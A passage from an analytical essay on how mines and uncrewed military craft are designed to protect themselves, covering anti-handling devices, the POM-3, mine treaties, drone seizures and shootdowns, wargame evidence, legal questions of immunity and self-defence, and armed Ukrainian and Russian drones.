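Designers responded by making the mine dangerous to lift. The treaty text *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) defines an anti-handling device as one "intended to protect a mine" that activates when someone tries to tamper with the mine. The device may be part of the mine, attached to it or placed underneath. A simple version is a spring-loaded switch that the mine's weight holds down until someone lifts the mine. Germany's Teller anti-tank mines of the Second World War already had spare sockets for such devices.

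Armies add anti-handling devices to make mines harder to clear. A minefield is useful because it delays an attack, and the delay is short if soldiers can quickly clear a path. In the checkpoint formula, L is the value of whatever the minefield guards, which can be very large even though each mine is cheap.

An anti-handling device cannot distinguish an enemy engineer from a child, or from a charity worker clearing the field ten years later. The campaigners who compile the annual *Landmine Monitor* report that children are more likely than adults to handle explosive items deliberately, often because they mistake them for toys, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). With such a device fitted, an anti-vehicle mine that would not explode under a child's weight can kill a child who tries to dig it up.

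### Russia's POM-3

The POM-3, an antipersonnel mine that Russia unveiled in 2015, can explode without anyone touching it. *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine (2022)* (F. and Jenzen-Jones, 2022) explains that the mine's seismic sensor sinks into the ground when it lands. The mine compares the vibrations around it with a stored catalogue of footsteps. If the vibrations match and are getting stronger, a small charge throws the warhead 1 to 1.5 metres into the air, where it bursts into about 1,850 fragments. One truck can scatter an estimated 600 of these mines by rocket, 5 to 15 kilometres away.

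There is good evidence that Russian forces used the POM-3 mine in Ukraine. Ukrainian bomb-disposal technicians found several in the Kharkiv region on 28 March 2022, along with part of a canister marked 2021. Ukraine did not own this type of mine or its launcher, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* (2022). F. and Jenzen-Jones, who work in arms identification, also recognised the mines from photographs.

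How well the mine works is less certain. The photographed mines had failed to deploy properly, so they confirm the design and the mine's presence but reveal little about the sensor. Human Rights Watch gives the lethal radius as 16 metres, while F. and Jenzen-Jones put the effective range at 8 to 13. *New Russian land mine poses special risk in Ukraine* (2022), a news report, states that the sensor can distinguish people from animals. No independent evidence supports a further claim that the mine's software recognises friendly soldiers. Footsteps do not show whether a person is a soldier or a civilian, and F. and Jenzen-Jones find it implausible that the mine can tell the two apart.

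It is not clear that Russia chose the POM-3's seismic sensor to stop people from clearing the mines. The sensor also lets the mine kill passers-by who would never have stepped on it, which may be reason enough for an army to want it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines in Ukraine* (2015) lists a seismic fuze as an option for older mines, so the idea is not new. Whatever the motive, a deminer who walks up to a POM-3 sets it off as any other pedestrian would, whereas an anti-handling device sets off a mine only when somebody touches it.

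### Writing restraint into a mine

Amended Protocol II, which governments adopted in 1996, is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons causing excessive or indiscriminate harm. It does not ban anti-handling devices, but it does limit how mines may resist clearance:

- An antipersonnel mine must give a metal detector at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron.
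- No mine may contain a mechanism designed to explode when an ordinary mine detector passes over it.
- If a mine deactivates itself, its anti-handling device must not be able to go on working afterwards.

Without the last rule, a mine could be dead to anyone who stepped on it and still kill the person who picked it up.

The protocol also limits how long some mines can remain dangerous. Antipersonnel mines that an army scatters from a distance must self-destruct after a set time. They must also self-deactivate, which means they stop working because an essential part, such as the battery, runs out for good. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Hand-laid antipersonnel mines must generally meet the same standard, unless soldiers fence, mark and monitor the area.

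The mine doesn't need to recognise anybody for this to work. For the first few weeks it is as likely to kill a farmer as any other mine is, but it can't kill anyone ten years later. Once the mine is in the ground, this limit doesn't depend on an officer's judgement or on how the war is going.

The protocol's weaker provisions depend on wartime conditions. Soldiers who lose a minefield to an enemy attack no longer have to maintain the fence around it. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruction or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and governments could postpone some of the requirements for up to nine years. The POM-3 mine reportedly destroys itself after hours or days, as the protocol requires, but there is little public information on how reliably.

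### The withdrawals from the Ottawa treaty

The 1997 Ottawa treaty goes further and bans antipersonnel mines altogether. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million of them. But its definition excludes anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which protect a mine from tampering, so members kept the right to use those. Austria recorded the same reading of Amended Protocol II, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

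Five members have now left the Ottawa Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland did so in January 2026. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that this is the largest number of departures from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, and that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again.

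In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (March 2025), the ministers justified withdrawing from the Ottawa Treaty by saying that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". They promised to keep protecting civilians under the law of war. Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* describes the underlying logic that a ban binding only one side puts that side at a disadvantage, especially against a larger army. In *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), Human Rights Watch argues that the withdrawals endanger civilians unnecessarily.

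These states withdrew because they feared what Russia, which had never joined the treaty, might do with its freedom to lay mines in a future war, not because of losses of their own. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in, as have 161 other countries, so the fear did not make withdrawal inevitable.

Ukraine's case is closer to exploitation. Its foreign ministry complained that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". In July 2025 Ukraine told the other members that it was suspending the treaty. They rejected the suspension because the treaty does not allow it, and does not let a country at war withdraw. *Landmine Monitor* found that Ukraine has been using antipersonnel mines. Russia's use of mines does seem to have helped end Ukraine's compliance with the ban, although a country fighting an invasion would have had strong reasons to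 want mines anyway.

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it had limited its own use of mines. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits and let senior commanders decide where to use mines. He kept the design restriction that the mines be "non-persistent," meaning that they stop working after a time.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

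A Q-ship would be a poor weapon against a cheap uncrewed boat. The British risked 70 to 100 men in each decoy because it could destroy a valuable submarine and its trained crew. An opponent who ambushed an uncrewed patrol boat would be risking people to destroy a machine, and the owner could afford to keep warning ships even after losing several boats. The opponent might still find the ambush worthwhile if he could capture the boat or if it was guarding something important.

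An uncrewed boat would have at least as much trouble as a submarine finding a place of safety for a ship's crew. Holtzendorff's case for abandoning warnings would also apply to uncrewed boats almost unchanged, because he wanted to sink more ships and frighten the rest, and neither aim involved protecting his own sailors.

Landmines show that a weapon with no life to lose may still be built to protect itself. Designers gave mines this protection because removing a mine opened the way to something they valued. The same reasoning applies to a sentry robot outside an ammunition store, but not to a robot scouting an empty road. Unlike a mine, which can only explode, a robot can back away, sound an alarm, lock its controls or call for help, so protecting it need not mean killing whoever touches it.

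The time limits would be the easiest of the mine rules to apply to autonomous weapons. Many small robots run out of battery within hours, and a designer could make a robot's self-protection end with its mission. A firing threshold would be harder to regulate. An inspector can check that a mine is as detectable as eight grams of iron, but an army can change a robot's software after the inspection.

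## What states do when uncrewed craft are attacked

Since 2015, states have shot down, rammed and carried off one another's uncrewed aircraft and boats. These incidents are better evidence than submarines or mines about whether opponents exploit a machine with nobody aboard. But they don't show whether opponents exploit a weapon that waits for more certainty before firing, because most of the craft were unarmed and none is reported to have fired on its attackers. Opponents could exploit only the patience of the owner, who might overlook the loss of a machine but not the loss of a crew.

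In each case it matters whether the attacker picked the craft because nobody was aboard, and whether the owner responded mildly for the same reason.

### Incidents in peacetime

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, as Lin-Greenberg recounts in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Although the jet's crew did not deter Turkey from firing, it probably explains much of the difference in Russia's response, since the two incidents were so close together. The jet was also a more expensive loss.

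On 15 December 2016 Chinese forces seized an underwater drone that an American ship, the USNS *Bowditch*, was operating 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. The drone was measuring water temperature, salinity and the speed of sound. China claimed to be protecting passing ships. The United States demanded the drone back, and China returned it five days later (Schmitt and Goddard 2017, *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*). Chinese sailors left the *Bowditch* and her crew alone, which suggests that the absence of people made the drone a more attractive target, although it was also small enough to lift out of the sea.

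The most expensive loss came on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. An Iranian general said his forces could also have shot down a crewed American patrol aircraft nearby but had chosen not to. If that is true, Iran picked the drone because it was empty. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombing. President Trump explained that "we had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

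The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) likewise credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. Trump's words are unusually direct evidence, but a president who did not want a war with Iran had good reason to emphasise that nobody had died. He also suggested that a "loose and stupid" Iranian commander had fired by mistake, which gave both governments a way to back down. The loss of a crew does not always lead to bombing, either. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack.

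Iran tried to take three more American craft in 2022, all of them Saildrones, small unarmed boats that carry cameras and radar and can sail themselves for months. On the night of 29 August, a support ship of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, began towing one away in the Persian Gulf. An American patrol ship and a helicopter went after the support ship, and the Iranians released the Saildrone about four hours later, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022).

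On 1 September 2022 an Iranian frigate lifted two Saildrones out of the Red Sea. Two American destroyers stayed close and negotiated with the frigate's crew, who gave the boats back at eight the next morning. Iran said its ships were removing a hazard to navigation. U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022) puts the boats at least four nautical miles from the nearest shipping lane, in an area where they had operated for more than 200 days without trouble.

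The Americans recovered all three boats without firing, but doing so took three crewed warships and three crewed helicopters. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Seizures Raise Questions About Unmanned Maritime Operations* reports that the two boats from the Red Sea came back without their cameras and satellite equipment. If the frigate's crew kept the equipment, Iran gained something from the seizure with almost no loss. Two days later, Iran's most senior general announced that his ships had orders not to "tolerate" foreign uncrewed vessels in their path.

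In March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that can carry missiles, over the Black Sea. According to the US military, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one of them struck its propeller, and its operators then brought it down in the water. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. The United States protested, released the drone's video and kept flying surveillance missions in the region. The Russian pilot may not have meant to hit the drone, since a collision could have killed him. The pilots may still have flown more aggressively around an uncrewed aircraft than they would have around a crewed one.

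None of the drone owners in these cases killed anyone in response. The evidence that the craft were attacked because they were uncrewed is weaker, since it depends on the attackers' motives. It is strongest for China in 2016 and Iran in 2019, when the attackers left a nearby crewed target alone.

### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

Few historical cases allow as close a comparison as Turkey's two shootdowns, so Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran an experiment. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior American commander. In the scenario, Katunia, a fictional country, has a territorial dispute with an American ally. A Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over the ally's territory, and the wreckage falls in Katunia.

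Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a crewed plane used for similar missions, and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

| What the teams planned or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed plane (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| A military operation to recover wreckage or remains | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
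| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Fear that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Seven games are very few, but the result on strikes is as clear as so small a sample allows. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group is 1 in 35.

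The teams also discussed their losses very differently. One team that had lost an uncrewed Predator agreed that it was "not going to war" over one, and an army officer on that team joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" An army colonel whose team had lost the crewed plane said the gloves were off.

All four teams that lost drones responded. One moved later flights farther from the border, another sent a second reconnaissance mission to show resolve, and a third planned a show of force. The fourth proposed to escort later drones with fighter jets and threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. The escort would put people back in danger to protect a machine, as did the warships that recovered the Saildrones.

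Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to an attack on a drone than to one on a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers saved the pilot. This suggests that the officers favored a stronger response when an attack could have killed an American, even if it did not.

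Nearly all the participants were American military personnel, but elected leaders usually decide whether to retaliate, and they may care more about public opinion. Each team responded to a single attack, with no opposing team to take advantage of its restraint. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated attacks could provoke stronger responses, especially from a country with few drones to lose.

### Does a mild response invite more attacks?

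A mild response to an attack on a drone keeps the crisis small, but it also makes attacking less risky for the attacker. Lin-Greenberg accepts this, and reports another wargame in which players were more willing to shoot drones down because they expected a weak response. *Game of Drones*, his earlier summary of the theory, predicts that drones will make clashes between states more frequent but less intense.

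Replacing crewed aircraft with drones could make war less or more likely, depending on how many more attacks there are. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival attacks one crewed aircraft in a decade, with a 10 per cent chance of starting a war. If drones replace the crewed aircraft, the rival attacks five in a decade, each with a 1 per cent chance. The chance of war over the decade falls to about 5 per cent. But if the rival attacks 20 drones, it rises to about 18 per cent. This example leaves out the pressure that losing 20 drones would put on their designers.

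A state may sometimes want its uncrewed craft to be attacked. According to Schmitt and Goddard's summary, the US Navy's plan for uncrewed boats included sending one towards a suspicious vessel to find out whether it was hostile, for example by drawing its fire. Arkin proposed the same tactic for robots on land. The tactic works only if the state can accept losing the boat and doesn't arm it to shoot first.

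Apart from any effect on retaliation, an uncrewed craft can also invite attack because destroying the wrong one kills nobody. This lowers C in the checkpoint formula. Suppose a navy suspects that a boat is laying mines, and it values the harm from a mine at 100. If the boat has a crew whose lives it values at 100, the navy's firing threshold is 0.50. If the boat is uncrewed and valued at 5, the threshold is less than 0.05. The navy therefore has a reason to fire sooner at an uncrewed boat, even though the boat's own side may have a reason to wait longer.

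On 29 November 2026, American forces destroyed an Iranian sea drone that they said was trying to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and they destroyed another on 3 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. forces destroy 2nd Iranian sea drone suspected of laying mines* (2026). Mines in a strait that carries so much oil would be reason enough to sink a crewed boat too, so these strikes do not show how much the absence of crews affected the decision. It did mean that nobody aboard would have been killed if the Americans had been wrong about either craft.

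### The war with Iran in 2026

Four years after the destroyers waited overnight beside an Iranian frigate, American forces destroyed two boats to save one Saildrone. By then the United States and Iran had been at war for more than six months.

In July 2026 the United States used three Corsair drone boats to strike a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran (Barrett 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). After that, Iran had an obvious military reason to attack such boats, whether or not it expected a mild response.

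Several Iranian claims followed in September. Iran first said it had captured an American underwater drone at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz, which The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* described as a repeat of an earlier effort. US Central Command replied that the drone, a Dive-LD, had malfunctioned and was an older model with no classified sonar or radar. The IRGC then claimed to have hit a Saildrone, hull number 5838, according to Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026). Iran released a video of a burning vessel, but an American official denied that it showed a Saildrone (Barrett, *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*, 2026).

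In the middle of the month, small Iranian boats tried to take a Saildrone about eight metres long. Central Command's spokesman said they failed after American forces "forcefully responded", and the military said it had destroyed two boats. Iranian state media reported that two fishing boats had come under attack off the southern province of Hormozgan and that several fishermen were missing. The two accounts, both given in *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (Toropin, 2026), probably describe the same event, though they disagree about what the boats were doing.

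The main difference from the earlier incidents was that in 2026 the Americans were already fighting Iran, so they had much less reason to fear that shooting would start a larger conflict. After the earlier Iranian claims, they may also have wanted to discourage further attempts and to deny Iran a captured drone to show on television. The drone's value does not explain the response. The military had long said that the technology in its Saildrones was commercially available and not sensitive, including in 2022, when it recovered the boats without shooting. In 2019 it lost a $130 million aircraft and did not bomb anyone in response.

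If that was the aim, it may not have lasted. In early December the IRGC said it had seized a Corsair in the strait and valued the craft at more than $1.5 million, according to Press TV's *‘Intelligence superiority’* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, and the American denial in September is another reason to treat the claim with caution.

The September shooting is the clearest sign so far that an owner may stop tolerating attacks on its uncrewed craft. Other American forces did the shooting, so the incident does not show that a machine became less restrained. People can still die over an unarmed drone if its owner has weapons nearby and chooses to protect it.

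### Is an uncrewed boat immune from seizure?

Under the law of the sea, a warship has sovereign immunity, so other states may not board, seize or otherwise interfere with it. Government ships on non-commercial service have almost the same protection. Uncrewed craft fit awkwardly into both categories because the main treaty, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, assumes that ships have people on them.

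The convention defines a warship as a ship of the armed forces that carries its country's marks, has a commissioned officer in command and has a crew under military discipline. Schmitt and Goddard conclude that an uncrewed vessel cannot meet this definition as it stands. It is also unsettled whether such a vessel counts as a ship. The convention does not define "ship", though it requires every ship to have a master and a qualified crew. Some pollution treaties use definitions broad enough to include many drones, because their purpose is to keep waste out of the sea whether or not anyone is aboard.

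A drone may be immune even if it is not a ship. The German navy's manual extends immunity to a drone controlled from a ship that is itself immune. The United States goes further and holds that any uncrewed craft used only for government, non-commercial purposes is immune, wherever its controllers are. Schmitt and Goddard agree, because state property is generally immune. On that view, China was wrong to take the *Bowditch*'s drone and Iran was wrong to take the Saildrones.

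Immunity makes the seizure unlawful, but it does not settle how much force the owner may use to prevent it. A state whose property is immune can protest, demand the craft back and send a ship to collect it, as the United States did in 2016 and 2022. Schmitt and Goddard do not discuss whether the state's sailors may also shoot the people towing the craft away. In 2022, Farzin Nadimi, an analyst at the Washington Institute, wanted clear rules for protecting uncrewed craft, but recognised that giving them the status of warships could endanger human lives if their owners then defended them more forcefully.

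### May a drone destroy the radar?

Herb Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, raised the same problem for aircraft in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense* (2016). When a fire-control radar, which tracks a target so that a missile or gun can hit it, locks on to a crewed American aircraft, the Standing Rules may let the crew treat this as hostile intent and destroy the radar with a missile that homes in on its signal. Lin asked whether the operator of an armed drone would have the same authority. He did not settle the question and expected the answer to depend on the circumstances.

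The rules can be read either way. A commander could argue that a drone is among the forces or property the rules protect. But the duty to defend belongs to a unit, and a drone's pilot may be thousands of kilometres from the radar. The case is easiest when the radar also threatens a crewed American aircraft nearby, because the rules allow other units to defend that aircraft.

When the drone is alone, there is good reason for it to wait. Radar crews may track aircraft they don't intend to shoot at, so a radar lock is weaker evidence of an attack than a missile in the air. Waiting for the missile risks only the drone, while a mistaken shot at the radar could kill its crew and start a war. With the values used for the cheap robot at the checkpoint, the drone's firing threshold is 0.95, and the risk of war would raise it further.

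In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys considers whether international law requires such restraint. A state may use force in self-defence only if the force is necessary and proportionate to the attack. Leys discusses the philosopher Heather Roff's argument that damage to an autonomous weapon is damage to property. Common law and American law forbid killing someone merely to protect property, so in her view an attack that damages only a machine cannot justify lethal force either.

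Leys rejects this argument because the laws of armed conflict differ from domestic criminal law. For example, the laws of war accept that soldiers may kill civilians by accident if they tried to avoid it, whereas domestic law makes no such allowance. He also rejects Roff's broader claim that a state defending itself with autonomous weapons can never act proportionately. Roff reasons that a state whose machines cannot die will be slower to stop fighting, and she would count all the foreseeable harm that follows. Lawyers judging proportionality usually compare the defensive force with the attack that provoked it, along with the casualties and damage.

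But he thinks Roff's point about property raises a real legal problem. States use autonomous weapons partly because losing one is less serious than losing a soldier, so claiming the same right to kill in response to either loss would be odd. If an attack threatens only the machine, and returning fire would endanger people, proportionality may require the machine not to fire back. On this reading, the law would require something close to Arkin's restraint margin.

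The law is not settled, however. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, assumes without explanation that an attack on "property or persons" can count as an armed attack. If that is right, a state could claim self-defence after losing only a drone, although its response would still have to be proportionate. Leys's position seems stronger for a cheap drone operating alone than for systems such as the satellites or radars that warn of a nuclear attack, which may also be uncrewed but whose loss could endanger millions of people.

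Mistaken self-defence also has more serious consequences for a state under international law than for a soldier, who is judged under the Standing Rules by what he knew at the time. The International Court of Justice has held that the test of necessity for states is "strict and objective", and Leys concludes that a state whose weapon fires in mistaken self-defence should expect to be held responsible. This is another reason to set a high threshold for an armed drone to fire in peacetime.

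### What changes in an armed conflict

These limits mostly disappear once two states are fighting. Enemy forces are lawful targets at any time, so a navy may attack them without showing that they threatened a person, or even a drone. The uncrewed craft also loses its immunity against the enemy.

| | Peacetime | Armed conflict between the two states |
|---|---|---|
| May the other state seize a military drone? | Generally not, if it is immune | Yes, as booty of war |
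| May the owner kill people to save it? | Disputed | Yes, if they are enemy forces |
| What limits the owner's use of force? | Necessity and proportionality to the attack | The duties to spare civilians and take precautions |

By this standard, Iran broke the law when it took the Saildrones in 2022, but could lawfully take a military drone from its enemy in 2026. Likewise, the United States did not need to justify shooting at IRGC boats by citing the danger they posed to a Saildrone.

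Schmitt and Goddard hold that if one state used an uncrewed vessel in hostilities against another state, it would start an international armed conflict, even if the only target was another uncrewed vessel. A drone that shot back in peacetime could therefore help start an armed conflict, in which its owner would no longer be legally required to consider whether protecting a machine justified killing people.

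Civilians remain protected in war, and the September shooting may have violated that protection. Small coastal fishing boats are exempt from attack, but Schmitt and Goddard note that enemy civilian vessels can become targets if they take part in belligerent activities. A crew trying to tow away a military drone would probably be doing so, but fishermen who had come closer out of curiosity would not.

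The duty to verify targets also applies at sea. Schmitt and Goddard argue that a commander who has an uncrewed craft available must use it to verify targets if it would help and conditions allow. A Saildrone carries cameras, so the one the Americans were protecting could have given them a close view of the people around it.

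## How self-protection is added to uncrewed weapons

In 2022 and again in 2026, American ships and aircraft went to rescue unarmed Saildrones. An owner who cannot send a warship to protect every small boat may want boats that protect themselves. Whether this removes the restraint margin depends on the kind of protection. A boat can dive when a fisherman approaches without harming him, but one that shoots at any vessel within 200 metres will eventually kill a fisherman.

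The table lists the main forms of self-protection, starting with the least dangerous to bystanders.

| Form | What it does | Firing threshold for lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding and evasion | Keeps the attacker from finding or catching the machine | Rises, because the machine can survive without shooting |
| Wiping data or self-destruction | Leaves the attacker nothing useful to capture | Rises if the machine only wipes its data, but a large explosive charge is itself lethal |
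| Non-lethal force | Drives off boarders or delays them | Rises for as long as it works |
| Returning fire | Stops an attacker who has already fired | Can stay high, because an incoming shot is strong evidence |
| Firing first | Stops an attacker before the first shot | Must be low enough to act on signs of hostile intent |

### Hiding and evasion

By 2024, Russian reconnaissance drones were dodging Ukrainian interceptors, which are small drones that hunt other drones and are usually steered by a pilot using a video signal. According to Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs Begin Using Net Guns to Counter Interceptor Drones* (2026), some Russian drones carried a receiver that detected this signal and switched on a jammer. Others had software that acted without an operator when an interceptor came close, but it could only make a programmed change of course and altitude.

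Since 2025 Ukrainian troops have found rear-facing cameras on the Shaheds they shoot down. These are Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that Russia builds under the name Geran and crashes into targets. The camera probably lets a remote operator watch for interceptors and steer away from them. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) reports that the newer, jet-powered Geran-4 relies on speed and altitude to escape the cheap interceptors that Ukraine depends on. At sea, the designers of Ukraine's Magura drone boat planned to make it harder to detect and able to submerge briefly, according to *Magura V5 naval drones to get anti-air and dive capabilities* (Euromaidan Press).

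In the checkpoint formula, evasion and thicker armour both raise the firing threshold. The costly robot is worth 50 and fires when p exceeds 0.67. If it can dodge half of all attacks, its owner loses only 25 on average when it holds fire against a real attacker, and the threshold rises to 0.80.

A Geran-4 that escapes an interceptor still carries its warhead to a Ukrainian city. The danger to people there comes from the drone's mission, and dodging creates no new reason for it to shoot at anyone on the way.

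### Leaving nothing to capture

The capture of an uncrewed weapon can be worse for its owner than its destruction. Russian forces recovered an intact Magura in November 2023 and could examine its radios and steering at leisure. Suppose the cheap robot at the checkpoint is worth 5, but its codes and software would be worth 45 to whoever took it. If an attacker carries it off, the owner's loss, L, is then 50, and the robot's threshold for firing falls from 0.95 to 0.67. If the robot can erase everything useful as soon as someone lifts it, L returns to 5 and the threshold to 0.95.

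Data wiping therefore protects bystanders as well as secrets. An even simpler method is to put nothing secret aboard, as with the Saildrones.

Explosives are a more dangerous form of self-protection. In October 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine showed reporters a new version of its Sea Baby, a drone boat that can carry up to 2,000 kilograms. Euronews (2025) reports that it has "multilayered self-destruct systems" to prevent capture, but gives no details of what sets them off or how large the charges are. A charge that burns a circuit board does little more than wipe data, but one that blows up the whole boat could kill everyone on the vessel towing it, much as an anti-handling device kills the person who lifts a mine.

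Much would depend on whether the trigger is manual or automatic. An operator watching through the boat's camera could wait until the people on deck had left, or could see that they were fishermen. An automatic trigger that responds to movement or a broken radio link cannot do either.

### Driving off boarders

Iran's seizures of the Saildrones drew the attention of the Joint Intermediate Force Capabilities Office, which develops non-lethal weapons for the US military. In January 2023 it published an article warning that opponents could use methods short of open war to exploit the unclear legal status of the Navy's uncrewed vessels (Joint Intermediate Force Capabilities Office, 2023). The subject is relevant to the office because its loudspeakers and dazzling lasers suit situations in which neither side wants to kill anyone. However, the article is not evidence that the Navy has fitted such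 equipment to its boats.

An uncrewed boat with a loudspeaker and a bright light could call for help while it warned the people approaching and then tried to make boarding unpleasant. These measures would not stop a crew determined to tow the boat away, but they might delay the crew until a helicopter arrived, and they would give a curious fisherman several chances to leave. Software could safely make these decisions without a human, because a mistake would do little harm.

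Russia's net guns, by contrast, are non-lethal because they shoot at machines. On 1 September 2026 an adviser to Ukraine's president reported that a Russian reconnaissance drone had a net gun to use against interceptors, and the next day he posted a video of another type of drone firing a net. When an interceptor appears in the rear camera, the operator can probably choose whether to dodge or fire. Nobody is aboard the interceptor, so a mistaken shot brings down a small drone, and the firing threshold could be very low without endangering anyone except a person under the falling wreckage.

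### Ukraine's armed sea drones

Ukraine gave its drone boats missiles after Russian aircraft began destroying them. The original Magura V5 carried 320 kilograms of explosive and rammed its target. Maguras sank three Russian warships in February and March 2024, but helicopters often hit the boats on the way, and their only defence was to swerve. Kyrylo Budanov, who headed Ukraine's military intelligence, said that year that specialists were trying to fit air defences to the boats. Each small hull had to hold equipment that could find an aircraft, lock on to it and shoot it down while the boat slammed through waves.

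The first reported success came on the last day of 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian sea drone downs Russian helicopter with anti-air missile*. TWZ's *Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats* (2025) describes the attack on fighter jets the following May, and Euromaidan Press' *A boat with no crew just shot down a Shahed* (2026) covers drone boats that launch smaller drones.

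| Date | Weapon on the boat | Ukraine's claimed result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 (reported) | SeeDragon missiles | One Mi-8 helicopter shot down and another damaged |
| 2 May 2025 | AIM-9 missiles | Two Su-30 fighters shot down |
| Early March 2026 | Small attack drone with a video link | One Ka-27 helicopter destroyed |
| April 2026 (reported) | Interceptor drone | One Shahed shot down |

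These claims come mostly from the forces that did the shooting. Videos show the Mi-8 and one of the Su-30s going down, and Russian military bloggers acknowledged the loss of one fighter. TWZ could not verify the loss of the other Su-30, and Budanov said there were no images of it.

Humans probably decided to fire in all four cases. Operators in Kyiv steered the earlier Maguras from more than a thousand kilometres away, and a unit of Ukrainian military intelligence launched the missiles in the first attack. The reports contain no mention of harm to bystanders, but their information comes largely from the two militaries, and neither had much reason to look for such harm. At least one civilian ship was close enough to pick up the crew of the first Su-30.

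Ukraine soon used the missiles to set traps as well as for protection. Vladislav Shurygin, a Russian military commentator, wrote that the Ukrainians had "lured it out and caught it", and that they had used the same tactic in December. British Q-ships, which carried crews, set the same kind of trap for submarines, but Ukraine risked only three uncrewed boats.

This history is strong evidence that designers respond to losses by adding self-protection. It is much weaker evidence that self-protection makes a machine less careful, because the Maguras were not restrained to begin with. They were attacking warships in an open war. When a Russian fighter makes an attack run on one, p is close to 1, so even the cheap robot's threshold of 0.95 would permit it to fire. The Russians also weren't exploiting any slowness to shoot, since the boats originally had nothing to shoot with. Designers can therefore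 add weapons even when no opponent has exploited a machine's restraint.

Russian commentators responded to the armed boats by arguing that Russia should stop sending crewed aircraft against them. One popular channel proposed using reconnaissance drones and Lancets instead, and Russia had already been using small attack drones to hunt the boats since May 2024. If both sides follow this advice, fewer people will die in mistaken shootings, at least at sea, because most of the shots will be at machines.

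The Sea Baby's machine gun is more worrying than an anti-aircraft missile because it can hit small boats, which civilians use. Naval News' *Ukraine unveils Sea Baby USV armed with rockets and machine gun* describes a remote-controlled 12.7-millimetre gun that the craft can use to defend itself. Another version carries ten rockets. The gun has automatic target capture and recognition, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU demonstrates new generation of legendary Sea Baby maritime drones* (2025), and one of the service's generals said software helps to tell friend from foe. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reports that people pilot the vessels remotely. It seems that software finds and tracks the target and an operator decides whether to shoot.

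Letting the software decide would probably require little new equipment, but it would require better categories. A fishing boat is neither friend nor foe, and software that recognises only Ukrainian vessels as friends might treat all others as targets. The boat Ukraine used as a drone carrier in 2026 also has a machine gun, which Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Naval Drone Carrier Intercepts Shahed UAV Using Air-to-Air Drone System* (2026) describes as "likely for self-defense". In wartime such boats mostly meet the Russian military. If Ukraine later used them to patrol a busy port, the armed boats would meet ferries, anglers and people who had drifted into the wrong channel.

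### Russian attack drones with missiles

Ukrainian helicopters and aircraft shoot down large numbers of Shaheds, and Russia has armed a few of the drones to shoot back. On 1 December 2025 a Ukrainian foundation published video of a Shahed carrying an R-60, a heat-seeking missile from the early 1970s, on top of its nose. TWZ's *Russian Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drones Now Armed With Air-To-Air Missiles* (2025) says it is nearly certain that a person controls the weapon.

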